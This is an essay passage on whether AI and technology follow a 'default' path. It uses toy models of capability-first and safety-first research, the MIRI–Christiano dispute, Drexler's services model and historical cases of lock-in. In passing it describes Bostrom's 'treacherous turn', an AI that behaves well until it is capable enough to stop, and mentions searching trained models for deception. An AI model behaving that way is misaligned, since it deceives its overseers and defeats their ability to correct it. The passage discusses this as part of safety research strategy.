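The best reason to keep the phrase is that many warnings that use it make good sense. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, warns that "the default trajectory" of AI is far too likely to end in human extinction. Read as a plain prediction, this warning fits poorly with the rest of the agenda, because the team does not think the scenario it calls the default will last. The agenda sets out four scenarios: an internationally coordinated halt, an American national project, a "Light-Touch" world of private companies under little regulation, and a stand-off in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. The team calls Light-Touch the default, but it also expects governments to become more involved and has "not seen a credible story"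 for how Light-Touch could stay stable in the long run.

The claim is easier to understand as a *conditional forecast* that catastrophe is likely if companies continue towards superintelligence with about the understanding and oversight they had in 2025. A doctor who tells a smoker what will happen "if you carry on like this" is also making a conditional forecast, and may fully expect the patient to quit. Such a forecast doesn't become false when people heed it. In the invented example above, the estimate of a 50% risk without a response was still correct after the campaign reduced the overall risk to 18%. Nielsen seems to mean something similar when he expects surveillance to increase risk "by default", since he has also discussed designs that might make it provably beneficial.

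The phrase also points to an asymmetry. A halt needs many governments to agree, monitor compliance and enforce the agreement, whereas Light-Touch continues for as long as they fail to agree. Warning governments about the default makes clear that they can end up on the dangerous course without choosing it. But Light-Touch is a default only for governments, since companies have to raise the money, build the data centres and start each training run.

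Calling a path the "default" tends to hide the condition a forecast depends on. Punto Informatico reported that by December 2026 OpenAI had paused training twice, Anthropic had postponed a major run, and six researchers from the evaluation group METR had been working inside Anthropic since mid-October. The president still opposed anything that might slow the technology. Whether this was still the trajectory MIRI's team had warned about depends on how much oversight would count as leaving it, which the word "default" doesn't specify. The team's comparison of its four scenarios is more useful. The team rates the danger of losing control of AI as low under a halt, medium under the threat of sabotage, and high under both Light-Touch and a national project. Those ratings may be wrong, but each has a stated condition, and none depends on which scenario is called the default.

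## The argument that both paths are sequences of emphasis

MIRI's team could rank four scenarios by danger without settling which was the default. A stronger claim is that, at least for research programmes, there is no default to identify. On this view, people who contrast AI's default path with a safer one are describing two orders in which researchers could do roughly the same work. In one, researchers first put most of their effort into capability research, which increases what a technology can do, and turn to safety later. In the other, they start by putting most of their effort into safety-relevant research, which lowers the chance or the size of harm. Each is a *sequence of emphasis*, a path described only by which kind of work gets most of the effort first and which gets it later.

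Some advocates think of the strategy in roughly this way. *Differential technology development*, a forum post that introduces a preprint on the concept, mentions "responsible innovation sequencing" as a name that was considered for it. But nobody seems to have published an explicit argument for the claim about defaults, so the premises below are a reconstruction.

### The premises

1. Every research programme divides its effort among kinds of work, and the division can change over time.
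2. A capability-first programme and a safety-first programme both do this.
3. The shares of effort, and their order, describe each programme completely.
4. A list of shares in order contains nothing about what would happen without intervention, or about who owes anyone a justification.
5. Therefore neither description contains a default.
6. "Safer" is a relation between two paths, so we can ask which of them is safer without calling either one the default.

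It is hard to deny that every programme divides its effort, since even a laboratory that ignores safety gives 0% to safety and 100% to other work. It is much more doubtful that shares and order describe a programme completely, because they leave out who does the work, who pays for it, and whether one kind of work needs results from the other.

Even if neither description contains a default, one path could still be the default. We can't tell which future is most probable by reading two research plans, because that depends on what funders, companies and governments are likely to do. They may well be much more likely to follow one plan than the other. The argument therefore shows only that nothing in the content of a research plan makes it the default.

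The claim that one research path is safer than another doesn't depend on whether there is a default path. We could compare the two even if one were certain to happen unless somebody intervened, just as a doctor can judge that an operation is safer than a drug without knowing which one the patient was going to choose.

### Two paths with the same total

In a model with invented figures, researchers complete ten units of work a year for ten years. On path A, they do nine units of capability work and one of safety work a year for the first five years, then swap the amounts. On path B, they start with one unit of capability work and nine of safety work a year, and swap after five years. Both paths end with 50 units of each.

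Suppose deployment becomes possible once researchers have done 40 units of capability work. Path A reaches that point after 40 ÷ 9, or about 4.4 years, with 4.4 units of safety work done. Path B has 5 units of capability after five years and needs another 35, which takes 3.9 years at the new rate. It reaches that point after 8.9 years, with 48.9 units of safety work done. The table adds a third path, on which researchers split their effort evenly throughout.

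| Path | Deployment possible | Safety work by then | If A is the default | If B is the default | If the even split is the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, capability first | Year 4.4 | 4.4 units | On time | 4.4 years saved | 3.6 years saved |
| B, safety first | Year 8.9 | 48.9 units | 4.4 years' delay | On time | 0.9 years' delay |
| Even split | Year 8.0 | 40 units | 3.6 years' delay | 0.9 years saved | On time |

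The choice of default changes only the last three columns, while the dates and amounts of work stay the same. If A is the default, supporters of B have to justify the deaths of everyone who dies waiting for medicines the technology would have produced. If B is the default, supporters of A have to explain why saving 4.4 years is worth giving up 44 units of safety work.

The model also has a simple structure. By year *T* researchers have done 10*T* units of work. If deployment has just become possible, 40 of those units went to capability, so the rest went to safety:

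safety work at deployment = 10*T* − 40

Every path that makes deployment possible in the same year therefore includes the same amount of safety work, and each extra year of waiting adds ten units. With a fixed budget and a fixed threshold, putting safety first is the same policy as arriving later. A supporter of path B who denies wanting a delay must expect the budget to grow or some safety work to speed up capability as well.

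Which path is safer depends on how safety work affects risk. Suppose that deployment carries a 50% chance of catastrophe if researchers have done no safety work, and that each unit of safety work lowers this by half a percentage point. Suppose also that other catastrophes have a 1% chance of happening each year until a successful deployment ends that risk. Deployment itself then carries a risk of about 47.8% on path A and 25.6% on path B. Including the risk of waiting, the totals are about 50% and 32%. Path B remains safer unless the other risks exceed about 7.7% a year, in which case the longer wait adds more risk than the extra safety work removes. This result is the same whichever path we call the default.

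### Principled and messy AI

A 2017 dispute is a good test of the argument because both sides wanted safe AI but disagreed about the order of work. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentions a post on why MIRI's researchers and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, were pursuing different research directions. It also announces a follow-up by Jessica Taylor on the motivations for MIRI's programme, "highly reliable agent design".

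MIRI's researchers wanted *principled* AI, built on a theory of reasoning that its designers understand. Christiano wanted to align *messy* AI, which developers find by automated search. One such search is gradient descent, which improves a program by making many small adjustments to its internal numbers. The resulting program may work very well without anyone knowing how.

One of MIRI's more abstract questions was how a system should reason under *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what it believes but would take too long to work out. For example, the millionth digit of pi is fixed, but someone who hasn't calculated it can reasonably give each digit from 0 to 9 a one-in-ten chance.

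MIRI's worry was explicitly about a default path. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, illustrates the distinction MIRI had in mind. Its designers understood the procedure that searched through possible moves, but they didn't understand in the same detail how its trained networks judged a position. MIRI's researchers expected that, on the default path, the most powerful reasoning would end up inside parts like those networks, where it might be directed at goals nobody had chosen. They wanted theorists to work out the principles of good reasoning first, so that developers could build that reasoning into the part they understood.

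Christiano took mainstream methods as given because safety researchers were a small fraction of the field and were unlikely to invent better methods than everyone else. He looked instead for ways to turn whatever methods succeeded into aligned systems that were nearly as capable. The two sides also disagreed about where capability research naturally leads. MIRI's researchers suspected that good reasoning has a simple core that theory could uncover. Christiano thought reasoning might be as untidy as biology, and the success of learned systems seemed to support him.

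In terms of how they divide their effort, MIRI's programme puts theory first and Christiano's puts work on learned systems first. Neither needs justification just for departing from the other. But this settles very little of the dispute, because the important questions were whether a theory of ideal reasoning would apply to real systems and whether researchers could align learned systems without one.

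Daniel Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work*, tried to answer those questions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder where he led work on technical AI safety. He knew of no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms to fix or prevent problems in a real AI system, and he found that few AI researchers outside MIRI strongly supported the programme. He estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned AI if researchers did relatively little other alignment work. After considering the alternatives, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, he lowered this to about 10%, which he called the figure relevant to his decision.

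These are rough personal estimates, and Dewey expected parts of his assessment to be wrong. But the difference between them shows that the sequence argument leaves out a forecast of what others will do. Two complete paths can be compared without predicting which one the world will follow, but a funder adding one grant to everyone else's work needs to predict that work, because the grant is worth less if others are likely to solve the same problem. That prediction is again the baseline of an action, and it can't be derived from a list of shares for MIRI's programme alone.

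One commenter on Dewey's post thought MIRI's approach had a further advantage because it might push mainstream research away from opaque designs, while Christiano's would always have to compete with developers who used opaque methods and didn't care about safety. This commenter treated the mainstream path as something safety researchers might change, whereas Christiano mostly treated it as a fact to plan around. Another commenter thought both programmes were very unlikely to close the performance gap between safe and unsafe systems.

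Mainstream AI did stay with learned systems, so Christiano was right to plan for them. But the principled path might still have been safer, even if there was never a realistic chance that the field would take it.

### Services and agents

Both sides in that dispute roughly agreed on what the mainstream was doing. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned that sort of agreement. Many writers on superintelligence had pictured a single agent with its own goals that makes itself smarter. Drexler thought AI development was instead heading towards a large collection of *services*, systems that each perform a task, such as translating a text or designing a part. Some of these services would do AI research and produce further services. Together they could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could do, without any one system being such an agent.

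In Drexler's model, agents are one class of product rather than "a natural or necessary engine of progress". Ordinary development produces services, and someone who wants a general agent has to build one on purpose. This reverses the older picture, in which AI development leads to a self-improving agent and people would have to work to maintain a world of limited tools.

Drexler acknowledged that his model is partly a description and partly a recommendation. One of his section headings calls adherence to it "desirable, natural, and practical", and each adjective needs different support. To show that services are desirable, he has to compare a world of services with a world of agents, which doesn't require a default path. Calling them natural is a forecast of what developers will do. They are practical only if keeping to them costs developers little, which depends on the forecast being right.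 If customers want agents that act on their own for days at a time, developers who keep to bounded services will lose business.

He also expected that superintelligent services would probably exist before strongly self-modifying agents appeared, and could help people manage those agents. This is differential technological development with services as the protection. But he warned that the same services could make dangerous agents easier to build. In Bostrom's terms the two technologies are coupled, so developing services first may shorten the time until agents arrive. The time between services and agents matters more to the comparison than whether either path was natural.

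Developers have since built and sold many agents. This counts against a strong version of the forecast, though not decisively, because Drexler allowed for agents that provide services. An agent that a company hires out for an afternoon to fix software fits his description quite well, as long as it stays within its task.

### Money and coordination

One objection to the sequence argument is that the capability-first path already has the money and momentum, so presenting the two paths as equals is misleading. Vanloqueren and Baret (2009) compared a similar pair in agriculture, genetic engineering and agroecology (which applies ecology to farm design), and noted that genetic engineering had attracted more research funding in recent decades. They asked whether its superiority was the only reason, or whether path dependence, in which early events determine which outcome later becomes fixed, could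 explain part of the difference. Their question makes sense only if a path can receive more money without being better.

Estimating how strong momentum is requires looking at the history of technology, but the model can show which kind of momentum matters. Suppose the world follows path A for three years, so that researchers have done 27 units of capability work and 3 of safety. They then do nine units of safety work a year for five years before going back to capability. Deployment becomes possible in year 8.9 with 48.9 units of safety work done, exactly as on path B. The three years spent mostly on capability did not rule out this outcome, because researchers changed course before they reached the threshold.

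The obstacle in this model is therefore whatever keeps the shares from changing, not past work. Examples include investors who expect products and researchers trained for only one kind of work. Even a late change may be worthwhile, since *Differential technology development* reports that the strategy can still be useful late in the spread of some harmful technologies.

A related objection is that, unlike path A, path B requires coordination. The shares in the model describe the whole world's research, and nobody controls all of it. If ten equal groups each do one unit of work a year, path B requires all of them to hold back on capability for five years, even though any of them might gain by not holding back.

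This asymmetry is real, and the sequence argument does not remove it, but it is easy to overstate because there are useful paths between the two. Suppose that only two of the ten groups care about safety and that they put all their work into it, while the other eight keep nine-tenths of their effort on capability until deployment becomes possible. Capability work then advances by 7.2 units a year instead of 9. Deployment becomes possible in year 5.6, with 15.6 units of safety work done instead of 4.4. The two groups have more than tripled the safety work without persuading anyone else, provided that the other eight don't respond by speeding up.

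Path A could also end well if everyone waited to deploy. By year 10 it has 50 units of safety work, slightly more than path B has when deployment becomes possible. But every group able to deploy would have to wait more than five years while owning a system it could sell. This is probably harder than holding back on research whose rewards are still distant, so the order of work affects how much coordination people will need later.

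### Whether safety research has to wait for capable systems

Another objection is that path B may be impossible to follow, because safety researchers need capable systems to study. Some people compare AI to nuclear fusion, where engineers can't do much to make a reactor safe until they know roughly how it will work. On this view, asking how an AI will learn, or how it will apply its concepts to new cases, is already capability research. Without experiments, researchers can't check their answers to these questions, and may develop an elaborate theory of a machine that nobody ever builds.

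Ordinary AI research provides some evidence for this. In reinforcement learning, programmers often discover that they have rewarded the wrong thing, or that the system isn't pursuing the reward as they expected. They have learned a good deal about both problems by building systems that went wrong, without setting out to do safety research.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied to Dewey that working out how to direct a system's thinking at the right problems would be particularly difficult late in development. Designers who lacked the theory would have to rely on guesswork and trial and error for many key decisions, and trial and error is a poor method if the worst errors come late. Dewey expected early systems to fail in informative ways, and he thought that alert researchers would learn from this. But he was fairly sure that some failures would not appear in early systems.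 His example was Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is capable enough to stop doing so.

The strength of this objection probably depends on the type of safety work. It is strongest for work that requires a trained model, such as looking for deception inside one. Logicians, by contrast, can study ideal reasoning with pen and paper, and diplomats can negotiate a treaty before a technology exists.

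Suppose that safety work is worth only a tenth as much if researchers do it before capability has reached 20 units, because until then they are mostly guessing. Nearly all of path B's safety work comes too early, so its 48.9 units are worth only about 6.9. That is still more than path A's total, which is worth about 2.4 because path A includes so little safety work before deployment becomes possible. A path with three years of capability work, then five of safety, then capability again makes deployment possible on the same date as path B, with safety work worth about 46.9 units.

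If safety research depends on capable systems, the best order may be to advance capability until there is something worth studying, then slow down well before the threshold. A serious difficulty is that this requires knowing roughly where the threshold is. If useful safety work requires a system that is already good enough to deploy, reordering earlier research will not help much, and safety will depend on whether people are willing to leave a finished system unused while they study it.

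### When the path changes the budget

The model has assumed that researchers always do ten units of work a year, but impressive results attract money. Suppose the budget doubles to 20 units a year once capability reaches 20 units, and the shares don't change. Deployment then becomes possible in year 3.3 on path A and year 7.8 on path B. Safety work at those dates still totals 4.4 and 48.9 units, and the dates are still 4.4 years apart.

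After ten years, however, researchers on path A have done about 178 units of work and those on path B about 133. Both totals include 80 units of capability work, but path A has about 98 units of safety work and path B about 53. The paths are no longer the same work in two different orders. This is the most damaging objection to the reconstruction, because shares and their order don't fully describe a programme if the order also determines how much work gets done.

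In the model, path A even has an advantage if its developers can wait. By year 7.3 they have done as much safety work as researchers on path B will have done when deployment becomes possible there, half a year later. Someone could reasonably argue from this for building capability first and using the proceeds to pay for safety. But that plan depends on two things that the model simply assumes. The new money has to move to safety in year 5, although investors may have supplied it in the hope of selling products, and everyone who could deploy from year 3.3 onwards has to wait about four years.

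Early safety work can also increase later budgets. Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants at that time to come from increasing the number of people who understood both AI and its risks. Those people could do more safety work later and train others. If this effect is strong enough, starting with safety may produce more safety work both early and in the long run, which would again favor path B.

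Some early choices change the value of later work without changing its amount. Soares gave the example of the programming language C, whose designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording the text's length at the start. The decision seemed minor, but it was still a major source of security holes decades later. Two paths with equal amounts of security research could produce software that differs greatly in security if only one path included some of that research before the decision.

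So the claim that both paths are the same work in a different order is false in general. It may be roughly true over a short period, when budgets are fixed and early results don't restrict later choices much. But we don't need it to compare the paths. We can compare paths with 178 and 133 units of work just as well as two paths with 100 each, as long as we estimate what each one leads to.

### The cost of changing paths

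A foundation deciding what to support also needs to know what it can change. In the original model, with its fixed budget, the total risk was about 18 percentage points lower on path B than on path A. If the world is on path A, and a campaign to move all of it to path B has a 5% chance of success and no effect if it fails, the campaign lowers the risk by about 0.9 points on average. If the foundation could instead get two of the ten groups to work entirely on safety, with the other eight behaving as in the earlier example, the total risk would fall from about 50% to about 45%. This smaller change would reduce the risk roughly five times as much as the campaign would on average, even though path B is much safer.

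Moving from path B to path A would be easier than moving from A to B. A company that left path B to work on capability could show investors early results, raise more money and give its rivals a reason to follow. A group that leaves path A to work on safety usually has much less to sell. One ambitious company may be enough to move the world from B to A, but nearly everyone has to agree to move it all the way from A to B, even though the difference in risk between the paths is the same in both directions.

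## What the history of technology says about default courses

How hard it is to change paths depends partly on whether technology would take much the same course whoever tried to steer it. If it would, the world has a default path in a strong sense, and people who campaign for a different order are mostly wasting their time. Nobody can rerun history to check, but several people have often made the same invention independently, and other inventions appeared long after they became possible. The conclusion we can draw from these cases depends on whether "the same course" means the same capabilities, order of arrival or designs.

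### Determinism, momentum and path dependence

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Mostly critics use the term, for a view they consider mistaken. In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended part of the view. He argued that how much room for choice an observer sees depends on the scale. Someone who follows one laboratory for five years sees people arguing and making choices that could easily have led to a different result, while someone who compares continents over five centuries sees much less room for choice.

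Dafoe also proposed a mechanism, *military–economic adaptationism*. A society can choose its technologies, but if it chooses weak ones, it tends to lose wars and markets to its rivals. Some rulers foresee this and copy the stronger technology, while others don't and rivals overrun them. Either way, the stronger technology spreads, although nobody chose the overall result. On this account, determinism should be most accurate when competition is intense and the technology gives its owners a large advantage. Japan's rulers, for example, let gunmaking dwindle during two centuries of peace and near-isolation, then rebuilt their forces on Western lines within decades of the arrival of American warships in 1853.

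Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion, and that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption. They also note that states overwhelmingly rely on technology invented abroad. This competitive pressure therefore explains the spread of a capability better than it explains who develops it first or when.

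People have more freedom to change a technology's course when it offers only a small advantage. Anders Sandberg's chapter *Differential technology development* reviews attempts to ban technologies and finds that none worked completely but some worked fairly well. Restrictions on human reproductive cloning seem to have held because hardly anyone wanted it. States banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. Bans tended to fail when many people wanted the technology and could develop it cheaply and in secret.

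The historian Thomas Hughes thought that governments and the public can decide a good deal about a technology's use while it is young, but less as it grows. A growing technology acquires factories, trained engineers and suppliers, and everyone whose job or capital depends on it has a reason to keep it going. Hughes called this *technological momentum*. His 1969 study followed hydrogenation, a high-pressure chemical process that the German company BASF developed to make ammonia. The First World War led BASF to enlarge its plants greatly. Afterwards its engineers looked for other uses for their skills and equipment, and turned to methanol and then to petrol from coal. By the early 1930s cheap oil had made that petrol unprofitable, but IG Farben, the group BASF had joined, had invested too much to abandon it easily. In 1933 the group accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi government.

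Momentum explains why a technology is hard to stop, but not whether another could have taken its place. If the outcome was path-dependent, small early differences could have led to a different technology. A determinist would expect a rerun of history to end in the same place despite those differences.

### Inventions that several people made at once

Inventions made independently by different people are the closest thing we have to a rerun of history. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent in 1876 a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, and Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, according to the technology writer Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions with several independent inventors. The cases date from 1420 to 1901 (Kelly, 2010) and include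 the steamboat, with five claimants, and the electric railway, with six. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once people had railways and electric motors.

The sociologist Robert Merton took this further in 1961. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 such "multiples", of which 179 involved two discoverers and a few involved as many as nine. Merton hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*) and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many results unpublished that other scientists later rediscovered. Merton also argued, as the historian John Hedley Brooke explains, that scientists care so much about priority because they know others are close behind. If so, a discovery with one discoverer may be one that others would have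 made if the first had not published.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under "still poorly identified" conditions, because historians know who succeeded but usually not how many tried and failed. Suppose, for illustration, that each team working on a problem has a 10% chance of solving it within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88% with twenty teams but 19% with two. A funder who cuts duplicate grants to avoid waste may therefore make a likely discovery unlikely.

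It is also hard to say when two discoveries are the same. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) defines the term as people independently expressing a "similar" theory or invention, without specifying how similar. James Rumsey's steamboat pushed out a jet of water, while Robert Fulton's had paddle wheels. They count as one invention if we define it as a boat powered by steam, but not if the definition includes how the boat is propelled. In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn described the same difficulty with twelve people who had each grasped part of the principle that energy is conserved. Some started from engines and others from physiology, and they seem to have discovered the same thing mainly to readers who already know the finished principle. Broader descriptions produce more multiples, so lists of multiple discoveries are much better evidence that inventors converge on capabilities than that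 they converge on designs.

The lists have another weakness, because their compilers looked for multiples and did not count everything else. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies of more complete populations. In a 1966 survey of academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. Clancy converts this to about 2.5% per project by assuming that people were on average halfway through. Structural biologists deposit finished protein models in a shared database before publication, and more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of the proteins. For American patents, formal disputes over who invented first suggest a rate of only about 0.02%.

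If an idea has a 2–3% chance each year of coming from someone else, the chance that nobody else publishes it for twenty years is between 54% and 67%. This estimate treats all ideas alike, but important ones attract more people. For example, the most popular group of related proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance is 10%, the probability that nobody makes the discovery in twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the "main trunk" of knowledge is fairly robust but the branches and twigs are not. These calculations assume that the yearly chance is constant, an assumption he admits may be wrong.

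Wars are a better test because they separate whole communities of researchers. After 1914, citations to scientists on the other side fell by 85% relative to their pre-war share, and the two sides' paper titles grew less alike each year. If science had one natural course, the two groups should have kept finding much the same things. Mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems of that kind. Clancy adds that the later reunion had no obvious large effect on the overall quality of mathematics, perhaps because each side had already found the most important results itself or heard of them.

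He thinks ideas are most fragile when their importance becomes clear only in hindsight, because few people look for them in advance. This can affect whether a danger arrives before the protection against it. Many people look for a capability with obvious military or commercial value, but few look for a protection against a danger that most people don't yet expect. The protection may therefore come decades later, even though it is no harder to develop.

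### Inventions that came late

Bernard Sadow applied for a patent on a wheeled suitcase in 1970, thousands of years after the invention of the wheel. Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, but it took until 1844 for a dentist, Horace Wells, to try it on patients. Sandberg mentions that the calculating machine Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century could probably have been built to the tolerances of his time, though most of it was not finished until 1991. He calls such technologies "sleeping beauties", which go undeveloped until somebody invests money or effort in them.

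Weak demand may explain some of these delays, but not all of them. Wheels on a suitcase help most on long, smooth floors, and matter less to travellers who can pay a porter. Ancient Mexican craftsmen made toys with wheels, but large carts would have been of limited use without draught animals. But wheelbarrows would still have helped on building sites, and surgical patients had always wanted relief from pain.

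In *No True Scotland*, Maas argues from premodern cases of surprising divergence that technology has more viable branches than we would naively assume. He also considers the objection that we may learn little from such cases about the modern era, when far more people are searching and news travels faster. Even so, there were still long delays in the twentieth century between an invention becoming possible and someone making it. In another extract on (Roughly) Daily, Potter draws on the historian Joan Bromberg to note that the ingredients of the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Einstein described the underlying effect in 1917, and Townes had the idea for the maser in 1951.

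The maser was also a multiple discovery, since Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov developed the same idea in Moscow at about the same time. Two groups can therefore make a discovery simultaneously even when it could have been made earlier. In this case, wartime radar work had recently given many physicists experience with microwaves. Simultaneous discovery is evidence that conditions had become favourable, but those conditions may have depended on a war or a government programme that could have come at another time.

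Late inventions are evidence against the idea that technologies have fixed dates, but they don't show that important capabilities can stay undeveloped forever, because all of them were eventually invented. A list of late inventions leaves out the technologies that nobody ever developed, and it is hard to know how many there are.

### How early adopters settle the winner

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" (1989) how chance can determine which design prevails. His model concerns technologies with *increasing returns*, which become more attractive as more people adopt them. This happens because producers learn from experience, suppliers make compatible parts, and users benefit from having the same system as their neighbours.

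Suppose, with invented figures, that technologies A and B compete. Half of the buyers initially value A at 10 and B at 7, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 7. Each purchase of a technology adds 2 to its value for everyone. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order and take whichever is worth more to them then. If the first two buyers happen to be ones who initially prefer A, the market goes as follows.

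| Buyer | Natural preference | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 10 | 7 | A |
| Second | A | 12 | 7 | A |
| Third | B | 11 | 10 | A |
| Fourth | B | 13 | 10 | A |

The third buyer would have chosen B if neither technology had any buyers yet, but A's lead of two outweighs that preference. Everyone after that also chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. Economists call this *lock-in*. If the first two buyers had preferred B, B would have taken the whole market.

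If the first two buyers have different preferences, each takes a different technology and the two are tied again. Each pair of buyers therefore has a 50% chance of deciding the winner, and after ten buyers the chance that one technology has won is about 97%. It is nearly certain that one technology will win, but nobody could have predicted which. Without the bonus for earlier purchases, the market would have kept splitting roughly in half.

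The winner may also be worse in the long run. Suppose that all buyers are alike, that A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with each purchase, and that B is worth 6 and gains 3. The first buyer takes A, and so does everyone after that. A is then worth 13 to the fourth buyer, but B would have been worth 15 if the first three had bought it instead. No one starts buying B because early buyers would have to accept a loss so that later ones could gain.

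A small, temporary subsidy would be enough to change this. The first buyer would choose B for slightly more than 4, and the second for slightly more than 1. The third would choose B without a subsidy, because B is by then worth 12 to that buyer and A is worth 10. The total cost is a little over 5. Delay raises the cost, as Hughes's idea of momentum would suggest, to a little over 18 if the subsidy begins after five people have bought A and to 40 if it begins after ten.

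Arthur's result requires increasing returns that continue for long enough and buyers who can't coordinate. If one company owned B and expected it to win eventually, it could sell the first few units at a loss and recover the money later. Critics of path dependence have emphasized this possibility.

### Typewriters and reactors

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985) that Christopher Sholes arranged the keys partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming. Typists then learned QWERTY because offices used it, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented another layout in 1936. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s found that the gain in speed from switching repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work, but almost nobody switched.

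Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the story in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990). They found the Navy's report badly documented, and pointed out that Dvorak, who had a financial interest in his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on this kind of study. A 1956 study by Earle Strong for the American government contradicted the Navy's findings: typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout did worse than typists who spent the time practising on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also described rival keyboards and public typing contests in the early years, so QWERTY had faced competition before it won.

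They later separated two claims. They accepted that history affects outcomes, but doubted that anyone had found a convincing case of a market getting stuck with a worse technology when people could have known better and fixed it. David replied that path dependence describes how a process works, and that a path-dependent process can produce a good result.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument about typing speed. But whether technology has a default course doesn't depend on whether QWERTY is inefficient. If another layout about as good could have won, the layout was contingent, even though fast mechanical writing was probably coming anyway. The argument that an owner will invest in a better technology is also weaker when the benefit is safety, because buyers pay for what helps them. If most of the harm from a dangerous design falls on strangers, the design can win in a market that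 looks efficient.

Robin Cowan's "Nuclear Power Reactors" (1990) traces the success of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy. Most of the world's power reactors are of this type, which uses ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Engineers had also developed reactors that used heavy water or gas and graphite, and Cowan cites evidence that some of these were better for generating electricity. The Navy chose light water for submarines, where compactness matters greatly, so American manufacturers already had experience with it when a civilian market appeared. They sold early plants at fixed prices that lost them money, and the US government promoted the design in Europe. Manufacturers learned more with each plant, and by the time the other designs were ready to compete, light water was well ahead. France abandoned its own gas-graphite design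 for light water in 1969.

It is hard to show that the losing reactor designs were better, because few people built them in large numbers. Britain persisted with gas-cooled reactors and struggled with them. Work began on Dungeness B in 1965, and the station first produced electricity in 1983. Supporters can answer that a design with so little experience behind it was bound to do badly, as the theory of increasing returns predicts. They may be right, but their answer makes it hard to test the claim that light water was inferior. Canada's heavy-water reactors worked well enough to survive, which at least shows that light water was not the only workable choice.

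The reactor case is better evidence of contingency than the keyboard because we can identify the early event. The Navy chose a design for submarines, and much of the civilian industry later adopted it. A different first customer might well have led to a different standard reactor, but nuclear power would probably still exist.

### Why research goes where a technology is already ahead

Arthur's buyers choose between finished technologies. Models of *directed technical change* apply similar reasoning to researchers, who choose which technology to improve. In "The Environment and Directed Technical Change" (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous modeled an economy with a clean and a dirty sector, in which profit-seeking researchers work in whichever sector will pay more for an improvement.

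Three forces affect that choice. An improvement to an advanced technology builds on a higher level, so the same percentage gain is worth more. The advanced sector usually has a larger market as well, if buyers can easily replace one sector's product with the other's. Against this, the backward sector's product is scarcer and commands a higher price. Leaving aside a small correction for the size of the new improvement, and assuming that research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors, the result is:

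profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research ≈ (clean productivity ÷ dirty productivity)ᵏ, where k = (1 − α)(ε − 1)

Here α is the share of machines in production, and ε, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily buyers replace one product with the other. If α is one-third and ε is 3, the products are good substitutes and *k* is 4/3. If clean technology is then half as productive as dirty technology, clean research earns about 40% as much as dirty research. Researchers choose the dirty sector, which gets further ahead, and next year clean research pays even less. When ε is below 1, the products are complements, which people need together. In that case *k* is negative, and researchers choose the sector that is behind because it is the bottleneck.

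A subsidy can reverse the first of these processes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that clean productivity is 50, dirty productivity is 100, and whichever sector has the researchers improves by 10% a year. If a subsidy moves the researchers to the clean sector, that sector overtakes the dirty one in the eighth year, and the researchers then stay without further payment. If the government waits ten years, dirty productivity reaches about 259 and the subsidy must last eighteen years. Acemoglu and colleagues combine research subsidies with a carbon tax, and find that temporary policy can be enough when the two products are strong substitutes. With weaker substitutes, dirty output keeps growing even after all the researchers have moved, so intervention has to continue.

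This limits how useful the model is for differential development. A safer reactor can replace a more dangerous one, but a vaccine doesn't replace a laboratory that makes viruses. A temporary subsidy for protections like vaccines may lead to their development without changing the profits from dangerous research.

Aghion and colleagues tested the idea on cars in "Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change" (2016). They compared about 6,400 clean patents (for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles) with about 18,700 dirty ones (for combustion engines), filed between 1978 and 2005 by some 3,400 firms and individual inventors. Because fuel prices differ between countries and firms sell in different places, they estimated the price each firm faced by weighting national prices, taxes included, by where the firm had patented in earlier years.

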